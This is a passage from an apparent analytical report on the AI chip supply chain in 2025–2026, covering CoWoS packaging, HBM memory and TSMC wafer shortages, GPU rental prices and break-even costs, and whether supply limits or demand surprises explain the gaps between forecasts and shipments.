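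The adjustment for difficulty caused more of the error in 2025 than the growth rate did. Annual capacity rose from about 310,000 wafers to 645,000, or 2.1x, close to Dean's assumed doubling. But the expected loss from harder manufacturing did not occur. CoWoS-L yields recovered, and a wafer of B200s carried more logic dies than a wafer of H100s. Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity also rose by about a tenth. The extra wafers and larger share together explain growth of 2.3x, which matches the growth in the die area Nvidia delivered. The match is partly a coincidence, because the unsold chips and the extra dies per wafer roughly offset each other.

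The difficulty Dean expected may still arrive later. If Rubin fills 5.5 reticles, a Rubin wafer will carry 44% fewer logic dies than a B200 wafer, a much larger loss than a factor of 1.2. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026) reported that packaging use per chip was rising steeply because chips were getting larger.

Accelerators will also have to share CoWoS lines with CPUs. AMD's Venice server processors will need about 50,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. The 2027 figure is a tenth of the 2.7 million wafers expected for the whole industry that year. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia's share will fall from 53% to 46%, although its use will grow 57%.

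### Outside packagers and Intel

Companies that package chips for others, such as ASE, Amkor and Powertech, are taking some of the overflow. The June report from *Economic Daily News* forecast that they would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. It estimated the gap between supply and demand at about 20%, falling to 10% by the end of 2026. Powertech has developed a rival to CoWoS-L and has already sold most of its capacity for the following year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech*.

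Adding these wafers to TSMC's probably overstates the relief. Zeng finds that ASE's growth comes mainly from testing chips and mounting finished interposers on substrates, which completes TSMC's wafers but doesn't add to their number. The outside packagers' new lines would be almost 30% of the industry's capacity at the end of 2026. But DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end accelerators shipped in 2027, leaving about 3.7 million for everyone else.

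Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the organic substrate only where two dies need to connect. The bridges pack tightly on a wafer, so little silicon is wasted, and package size no longer depends on how many interposers fit on a wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, also sends power vertically through the bridges, which helps with the next generation of HBM.

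Google chose Intel's EMIB-T over TSMC's CoWoS-L for a coming TPU, according to *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026). It has also reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). If Intel delivers, this would add substantially to packaging capacity, but too late to affect shipments in 2026 and probably most of 2027.

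The main risk is yield. Intel has shipped ordinary EMIB for years, but SemiAnalysis warns that the bridges in EMIB-T are harder to make in volume, and Google's fallback would be the same crowded CoWoS lines. In December 2026, Intel said it had started making the first batches of an EMIB-T package about 120 millimeters square and had validated memory from all three HBM makers. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) points out that Intel still has to show it can assemble such packages reliably in large numbers.

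In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when analysts asked about EMIB (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October he said he knew of no other company producing five-reticle packages in volume. Wallstreetcn reported from the same call that TSMC plans 13 more chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad.

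## High-bandwidth memory and logic wafers

In late 2024, packaging was the scarcest of an accelerator's three main inputs. A year later, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the scarcest, and by mid-2026 TSMC also couldn't make enough of its most advanced logic wafers to meet demand.

### How HBM is made

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The memory maker etches thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM chip, fills them with copper and grinds the chip thinner than a sheet of paper. It then bonds 8 or 12 of these chips in a stack on top of a base chip that exchanges data with the accelerator. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, about 11% of stacks would fail.

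SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM because they make nearly all DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* puts their share of the DRAM market at well over 90%. A newcomer would have to match their DRAM, learn to stack it and then get accelerator designers to approve the stacks.

The same factories make HBM and ordinary memory. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a blog post, says HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. It also cites an estimate that HBM's share of SK Hynix's DRAM output was near 30% in 2025 and would approach 40% by 2027. If those are shares of wafers and total wafer output stayed fixed, the company's output of ordinary memory would fall by a seventh.

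Memory makers could avoid this trade-off by building more factories, but that takes years. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that SK Hynix's planned plants are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027. The market research firm IDC (2026) also blames "deliberate supply discipline", meaning the big producers put profits ahead of volume.

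### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It worked out supply separately for each:

- For logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up because TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity.
- For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.
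- For CoWoS, it used analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity.

It then converted the number of chips each designer made into components. For logic wafers:

wafers used = chips made ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Chips made" includes Nvidia's and AMD's unsold and half-finished chips, because those chips also used components. Epoch AI also moved the supply windows earlier, to when factories would have made the parts for 2025's chips.

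Many inputs, such as yields and wafer prices, are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range with a most likely value. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the shares and repeats this thousands of times. The published results are the median and the range containing the middle 90% of the calculated shares.

The four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. A later version of the estimate, which Epoch AI breaks down by quarter, puts the shares at 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The logic share is lower mostly because the later version counts a larger total supply, about 3.8 million wafers instead of 3.2 to 3.5 million, partly because it assumes a shorter delay between wafer and finished chip. Both versions imply that the designers used roughly 400,000 wafers.

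The HBM result has some outside support, since TrendForce's estimates of the four designers' shares add up to 95%. But the study doesn't measure chip volumes directly, so errors in Epoch AI's sales estimates carry over to its results. It also leaves out any stocks of parts held for Google and Amazon, which probably makes the two companies' use look too low. And because it measures HBM in dollars, a price increase would look like an increase in supply.

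### What a high share can show

With a 90% share of HBM, the designers can't get much more by taking supply from other buyers, so they have to wait for new capacity. This suggests a bottleneck, but almost nobody else uses HBM, so their share would be high even if memory makers had spare capacity, as long as they kept output in line with orders.

Epoch AI warns against reading the remainder as spare capacity, because it can include purchases by other chip designers, idle lines, parts in storage and errors in the estimates. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers used only 64% of HBM, but Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect at the end of December. Samsung alone reportedly shipped them about 7 million stacks that month, worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or around a fifth of the quarter's market. SK Hynix has said that its HBM has been sold out since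 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*.

The better evidence of an HBM shortage is that suppliers have sold out and customers are willing to pay for new factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that large customers offered to finance SK Hynix's production lines and the lithography machines for them.

### From packaging to memory

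The quarterly shares show the change clearly, although they are less reliable than the annual ones:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC's expansion eased the packaging shortage, but in mid-2025 the CoWoS-L lines that Blackwell needs reportedly stayed tight while inventory built up on the older CoWoS-S lines. An average across both therefore understates how tight CoWoS-L capacity was.

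HBM became scarcer because US chip designers wanted far more of it. The end of most sales to China freed some supply, but Nvidia's purchases alone rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, raising its share of the market from 46% to 69%. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, an H200 has 141, a B200 has 192 and a B300 has 288.

The move from the B200 to the B300 was enough to shift the bottleneck from CoWoS packaging to HBM. The CoWoS wafers behind 2025's shipments could have held about 9.1 million Blackwell packages. Epoch AI estimated that about $31.6 billion of HBM was available for that year's chips. At $15 a gigabyte, filling all the wafers with B200s would have taken $26 billion of HBM. Filling them with B300s, which take up the same space but have taller memory stacks, would have taken $39 billion.

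Rubin should loosen this limit somewhat if the goal is computing power. It has as much HBM as a B300 but more computing power, so each gigabyte supports 3.5 times as many H100e at 8 bits, though only 1.6 times as many at 16 bits. Operators who need memory for long agent sessions get no extra capacity per chip.

### Component spending

Spending on components by the four designers more than doubled in 2025, in billions of dollars:

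| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 2.6x |
| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 | 2.3x |
| CoWoS | 4.0 | 8.3 | 2.1x |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 1.9x |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | 2.4x |

Epoch AI finds that HBM's share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. With uncertainty about the cost of HBM alone, the range is 48% to 56% for the first date and 60% to 67% for the second. If the other costs could also each be wrong in the least favorable direction, the ranges widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%. These wider ranges overlap, but only an unlikely combination of errors would erase the increase.

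Ordinary memory has become much more expensive since then. Borecraft's *Cloud giants have pre-booked the memory market into 2028* lists TrendForce projections that DRAM contract prices would rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and another 58% to 63% in the second. The two increases would together triple the price in six months.

A rise in the price of ordinary memory could push up the price of HBM. If HBM needs three times the wafer capacity per bit, selling it at $15 a gigabyte earns the same revenue per wafer as selling ordinary memory at $5, but HBM has the added cost of stacking. Once ordinary memory sells for more than $5 a gigabyte, a memory maker has little reason to keep converting lines to HBM unless accelerator designers pay more for it.

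### Logic wafers and the move to 3 nanometers

Advanced logic was a softer limit in 2024 and 2025. TSMC had little idle capacity, but AI companies could afford to outbid the phone makers, PC makers and others using its lines. A wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of Blackwell's. If 60% of them work, a $17,500 wafer yields 36 good dies at almost $500 each. A B300 contains two and sells for about $43,000, so even doubling the wafer price would add only about 2% to the chip's price.

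TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. In June 2026, its CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that he would keep prices stable despite the shortage (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). About a week later, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported that prices were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year. Accelerator designers could pay far more than a 15% increase, so TSMC's decisions about whom to supply probably matter more than its prices.

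Rubin makes those decisions harder because it uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which Apple's chips, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 also use. Hopper and Blackwell chips use the 5-nanometer family. Apple probably used more 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than the four accelerator designers combined.

Nvidia shipped about 2 million GPUs in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If all of them had been Rubins, with two dies as large as Blackwell's and the same 60% yield, they would have needed roughly 37,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity was 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode, so Nvidia would have needed more than a fifth of it even if it shipped no more GPUs.

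### AI 2027's claim about wafers

In an April 2025 supplement to AI 2027, Dean judged wafers very unlikely to limit AI chip production within three years, because accelerators had used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced process families in 2023.

Wafer use then more than doubled two years in a row. It started from about 66,000 wafers a year, or 3% of the 2.2 million that TSMC could make annually in early 2024. On Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 180,000 in 2024 and almost 400,000 in 2025. If use doubled again in each of the next two years, it would reach about 1.5 million in 2027.

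That would still be only 40% of the world's 2025 output of 3- and 5-nanometer wafers, in line with Dean's figure. But Dean counted the two process families together. If all the new chips used the 3-nanometer process, 1.5 million wafers would take up about three-quarters of TSMC's mid-2026 capacity for it.

The claim held in 2025, but by late 2026 it looks too strong. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity were all short, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it and Amazon's chip unit getting a larger share of the 3-nanometer lines. Wei said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Still, total shipments in 2026 are on course to match or slightly exceed Dean's forecast, so the shortage has not yet held production below it.

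TSMC is adding capacity, but much of it will arrive late. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometer factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, 张雅琦 of Wallstreetcn reports. In October 2026, Wei said that customers kept raising their orders and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC's revenue shares also suggest that AI chip buyers have less capacity left to win by outbidding other customers. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips as well as server and PC processors, brought in 68% of revenue that quarter, and smartphones 21%.

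### Memory supply in late 2026

SK Hynix has quickly pushed back its forecast of when the memory shortage will end. In October 2025, it expected HBM to stay tight through 2027. By July 2026, its chief executive was calling 2027 the "worst year" of a memory shortage that would last until 2030 (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, the company warned that the shortage could persist through 2030 and said long-term agreements already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

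Customers asked SK Hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). That probably overstates the gap, since buyers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they need and to ask several suppliers at once. Nvidia reportedly cut the memory bandwidth it specified for Rubin systems by 13% so that more of the available HBM would qualify, which is stronger evidence of a shortage. A count in H100e would not reflect this reduction in bandwidth.

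AI demand for memory is hurting makers of phones and PCs. AI orders and multi-year contracts take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Phone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, which IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to memory costs. IDC expects shipments of 953 million phones in 2027, 314 million fewer than in 2025, at an average price of $682, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The fall is sharpest for phones under $200, which IDC expects to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. IDC also expects PC shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027 and sees no relief until late 2028, according to Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*.

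The 314 million missing phones free up little memory for accelerators. If each had held 4 gigabytes, together they would have used about 1.3 billion gigabytes of DRAM. The same wafers would make a third as much HBM, enough for about 1.5 million B300s, which is fewer than Nvidia now ships in a quarter.

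## GPU rental prices and delivery times

Shortages of memory, packaging and wafers limit the supply of GPUs, and rental prices reflect how hard buyers compete for them. Companies without enough chips rent from hyperscalers or from neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs. Prices vary widely. In June 2026, *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) cited an H100 on the marketplace Vast.ai for $1.87 an hour, while the hyperscaler prices in *Spotlight* (2026) went above $12.

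GPU rental prices differ partly because rental terms do. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop whenever they like. Spot customers usually pay less, but the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. Contract customers commit for months or years and pay for every hour, whether or not they use the GPU.

### What an hour of an H100 costs to provide

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) gives the inputs for a break-even price. An eight-GPU server costs $285,000, about what eight H100s cost in 2025 plus the usual 38% for the rest of the server. Networking and storage add 18%. The owner pays this off over five years at 9.33% interest, spends 3.5% of the purchase cost on operations each year, and pays $150 a month per kilowatt for data center space. The server draws 10.2 kilowatts, with another 10% for overhead.

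The yearly cost before electricity is $87,200 for the loan, $11,800 for operations and $20,200 for space, or $119,200 in total. Eight GPUs running all year provide 70,080 GPU-hours, so each GPU-hour costs $1.70. The table adds electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Cost per GPU-hour sold | Rented all the time | Rented 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | $0.58 | $0.83 |
| Rest of the server | $0.23 | $0.33 |
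| Networking and storage | $0.15 | $0.21 |
| Interest | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Operations | $0.17 | $0.24 |
| Data-center space | $0.29 | $0.41 |
| Electricity at full power | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Break-even price | $1.91 | $2.64 |

Any rental price above the figure in the last row is the owner's margin. The first column applies to contracts and the second to on-demand rental, where some GPUs always sit idle.

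The break-even price depends most on how long the chip earns money. Recovering the cost in three years instead of five raises the contract break-even from $1.91 to $2.57 an hour. Interest matters less, though rates differ widely between borrowers. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt, but that buyers of its newer bonds want 15% to 16%. An increase from 7% to 15% adds about $0.26 an hour to the break-even.

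*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* calculates almost the same break-even, $1.89, but the match is partly luck. The paper assumes a server that costs 40% more, which raises the break-even, and leaves out interest and data-center space, which lowers it.

After buying a server, the owner can avoid only the cost of operations, space and electricity, about $0.67 an hour. Renting the server out at any price above that loses less money than switching it off. Rental prices can therefore fall far below $1.91 an hour without causing owners to withdraw any GPUs from the market.

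### How to read a change in price

The rental price of an older chip can fall because owners have GPUs they can't rent out, or only because a better chip exists. A B200 costs about $14,600 per H100-equivalent of computing power, 43% less than an H100 at its 2025 price, so H100 rents could fall by roughly that much with every GPU still in use. A fall in rents suggests that GPUs have become easier to get only if it is clearly larger than the fall in the cost of computing power.

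A rising rental price for an old chip is much stronger evidence of a shortage, because better chips should push that price down. The main alternative explanation is that new servers have become more expensive, which happened in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, server makers raised prices by more than their memory costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. But this explanation also involves a shortage, further up the supply chain.

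### H100 prices from 2023 to 2026

The prices below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite is a weighted average of prices from many kinds of sellers. The contract ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
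| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

In 2023, one-year contracts cost about $3.00. Owners needed about $2.20 to break even at that year's chip price, so they earned a large margin, as one would expect in a shortage.

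From the second half of 2023 to the end of 2024, the midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 contracts fell by a third, to $2.00 per GPU-hour. Most of the fall looks like the end of the 2023 shortage premium, since contract prices finished 2024 close to break-even rather than far below it. Better chips can't explain most of the fall, because the purchase price of an H100 fell only 8% from 2023 to 2024 and Blackwell had barely begun to ship. Customers signing in late 2024 knew that Blackwell would arrive during their contracts, which probably lowered prices somewhat.

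By October 2025 the one-year rental price of an H100 had fallen another 15%, to $1.70. The average price of new computing power fell by almost 40% that year as Blackwell took over, so H100 rents fell much less than the new chips alone would suggest. At $1.70, buying a new H100 to rent out no longer made sense, but owners of existing ones still earned far more than their running costs. The 2025 decline in rents is therefore weak evidence of a surplus at best.

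The price then rose 41% in six months, to $2.40 in April 2026, for a chip more than three years old. SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers were sold out. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so it has some financial interest in a busy market, but Silicon Data, a competing data company, also reported a rise. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices for all chips had fallen in 2025, but that prices for on-demand GPUs at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January.

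H100s were still expensive to rent in the fall. A transaction-based neocloud index stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). H100 prices rose in the last full week of November.

Prices for four- and five-year contracts are mostly private. AI labs dominate this part of the market, with deals for 24,000 GPUs or more at a time. SemiAnalysis estimates that the GPUs' owner typically earns an annual return of 10% to 20% on such a deal, which would put prices fairly close to cost. A long commitment doesn't always bring a discount, though. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure future supply.

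### Blackwell prices

Data from Ornn, a company that compiles prices from completed transactions, show a much steeper rise for newer chips. The table combines spring figures from Tunguz, a blogger and investor, with fall figures from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peak prices, reached between mid-October and November 11, are calculated from the percentage declines that followed.

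| 2026 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.03 | $2.31 | – |
| Six weeks later | $3.15 | $4.95 | – |
| Fall peak | $7.80 | $9.90 | $14.30 |
| November 23 | $6.53 | $9.07 | $10.87 |

The H200's price is the most informative of the three because the chip dates from 2024. The price nearly quadrupled between March and November, even though Blackwell was shipping in the millions and Rubin was coming.

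Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 then fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centers, had cut prices for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35%, and Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s (自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026)). The Blackwell cut, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, brought small clusters down to the price Anthropic and Google pay for large orders. SpaceX was offering the H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's current price.

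Even so, Blackwell rents remain far above cost. Applying the H100 calculation to a B300 at its 2025 price, with twice the power, gives a break-even rent of about $3.35 an hour. If server prices have doubled since then, the break-even is about $5.70. At the 2025 price and a rent of $10.87 an hour, a fully rented B300 server would pay for itself in about 10 months. A real glut should push rents toward running costs, but in late November they were still far above them.

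Some rental prices were rising. In the week to November 28, the B200's implied rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Elon Musk said that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper but that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has an interest in the market believing this. But SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s to run its Grok models, and wanted only chips that were already switched on.

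A B300 rents for about four times as much as an H100 but has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, so each H100e costs more on the newer chip. But the B300 is cheaper for running agents. Li's inference index implies that a B300 in an eight-GPU server does about 13 times as much of this work as an H100, so the work an H100 does in an hour for $2.74 would cost about $0.83 on a B300.

### Delivery times

UBS analysts estimated in early 2024 that the wait for Nvidia's AI GPUs had fallen to 3–4 months, from 8–11 months in 2023. A chip takes about 16 weeks to ship after its logic die is finished, so most of the 2023 wait was due to a backlog of orders, which had largely cleared by early 2024. Rental prices fell over the same period.

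For current systems, the wait until a rented cluster starts running is the more useful figure, and it also depends on buildings and power. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of new Blackwell clusters starting in June or July, but customers had already booked all capacity due before August or September, so a new customer faced a wait of around five months. In early December, buyers could reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027, a wait of two to three months. That is shorter than the time it takes to make the chips, so the sellers must already have had chips in hand or in production that no customer had reserved.

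### Why the signal is weak

Most accelerators never have an open-market price. Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves, and for most of 2026 nearly all new rental capacity went into contracts of up to five years. Short-term prices are set by the small remainder, so modest changes in supply can move them sharply. SemiAnalysis attributes November's fall in prices partly to over 600 megawatts of capacity from an Nvidia-backed program, mostly for one- to three-year contracts, and about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had to give up under new US export rules. Even if all this capacity were filled with GB300s, it would hold about 430,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100e, roughly 2% of the stock expected at the end of 2026. SpaceX plans to build up to 3 gigawatts, partly for short-term rental, which could have a larger effect on prices in 2027.

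Posted prices can also stay flat during a shortage. Providers usually keep their on-demand price fixed and let the share of GPUs in use vary, so SemiAnalysis considers utilization a better guide to demand. In early 2026, the range of on-demand H100 prices didn't change before the chips sold out. SemiAnalysis' composite price fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose 38%. The composite gives the most weight to hyperscalers, which probably explains why it stayed nearly flat.

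Renters may over-order in a shortage, as memory buyers do, which exaggerates demand during the shortage and supply once it eases. Direct evidence is scarce, but The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers saw signs that AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in November.

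The indices don't measure the same thing, and their levels can be far apart:

- In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, 29% above the transaction index. The advertised sample had only 36 listings.
- *AquiLLM* (2026) found H100s at $1.99 to $3.49 on one specialist cloud in September and about $7 at Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's eight-GPU machines cost over $12 per GPU in June.
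- *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* reports a 24% rise in B200 prices in March 2026. Ornn's B200 price more than doubled in the six weeks from early March.
- Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group includes the B200 and B300, which were hardly available at the start, so much of the rise could come from the changing mix.

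The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 and 76% more memory, but Ornn's price for it is more than twice the $2.74 for an H100 a few weeks earlier. This gap is hard to explain unless memory had become extraordinarily valuable to renters or the two indices cover different kinds of deals. The direction of a single index over time is therefore safer evidence than a comparison of levels between two. The choice of index may soon matter to traders too, because the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*).

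Rents are also a poor guide to what AI companies earn from the chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that rents rose in 2026 while cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic drove the price of AI tokens down sharply. Use of AI surged, but customers' spending on it slowed sharply.

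## Whether supply or demand explains the gaps

Rents alone can't show whether forecasters misjudged what factories could make or what buyers wanted. Combined with shipments they can, through a test from introductory economics:

| | Price above expectations | Price below expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity above expectations | Buyers wanted more than expected | Supply outran demand |
| Quantity below expectations | Supply fell short | Buyers wanted less than expected |

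Buyers bid up the price both when they want more chips than expected and when factories make fewer than expected. Output rises only in the first case, as manufacturers respond to the higher price by making more.

The test shows whether supply or demand differed more from expectations, but it can't rule out a smaller surprise in the other. It also needs an expected price, which hardly any forecaster published, so the table below compares rental prices with the cost of providing a GPU-hour. The table treats long waits as a sign of a high price because Nvidia and TSMC often make customers wait when they could charge more.

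| Year | Shipments against forecasts | Price | Larger surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Above | Rents well above cost, long waits | Demand |
| 2024 | Above | Rents down to about cost, short waits | Supply |
| 2025 | Above | Rents down, but by less than the cost of new computing power | Demand, weakly |
| 2026 | Slightly above so far | Rents for old chips up sharply | Demand |

The 2023 shortage had inflated rents at the start of 2024, so supply that year was catching up with demand more than passing it. The conclusion for 2025 is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that H100 rents should have fallen as fast as Blackwell cut the cost of computing power. In 2026 quantity was close to expectations but price was very far from them, which is consistent with a jump in demand that factories couldn't meet quickly.

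In no year were there both fewer chips than forecast and higher prices. This is a serious problem for the simplest supply explanation, because a limit on supply can only reduce shipments, and most of the forecasts were too low. The phone market does show this combination, with fewer phones and more expensive memory, but mostly because AI buyers bought the memory.

The test works badly on TSMC itself. Qasim and Tyagi (2026) found in *TSMC postQ* that the company's wafer shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 4.8% above analysts' expectations, while its average price was below them. That would normally mean that supply had outrun demand, but TSMC's factories were running at 96.6% of capacity. Revenue from its 2-nanometer process, the newest and most expensive, was about half of what analysts expected, which would lower the average price even if no customer paid less.

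### The case for supply limits

A more plausible supply explanation is that shipments would have beaten the forecasts by much more if factories had been able to make more chips. At least one component has been in short supply every year since 2023, starting with packaging, then memory, and by 2026 also 3-nanometer wafers. Large customers offered to finance SK Hynix's production lines, which suggests they could not buy enough memory elsewhere.

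In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck and that he should not worry about anything else. Six months later, he said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed the extra capacity that Intel's rival process would bring. KGI bases its forecast of each customer's share of CoWoS on what TSMC can supply, because demand far exceeds supply.

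Some limits were technical, and a better demand forecast would not have removed them. In March 2026, KGI cut its estimate of Rubin's share of Nvidia's packaging for the year to below half. Rubin needs HBM4, a new generation of memory, and SK Hynix's version fell slightly short of Nvidia's latest standard. KGI thought a redesign of the base chip could delay shipments by about three months. This was a true supply failure, but Nvidia could sell more Blackwells in the meantime, so it affected the mix of chips more than the number.

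According to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, TSMC's management said in April 2026 that new factories take two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and that supply would stay very tight through 2027.

### The case for a surprise in demand

The same delays support the opposite explanation. Suppliers build to meet the demand they forecast, so if a factory takes two or three years to build, a shortage today mostly means that their forecasts from two or three years ago were too low.

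TSMC's capital spending fits the supply explanation well. TSMC spent an average of $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. It spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025, including $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, which leaves about $30 billion for 2023. It therefore invested less in the first two years of the AI boom than in the two years before, and by 2026 it was short of wafers.

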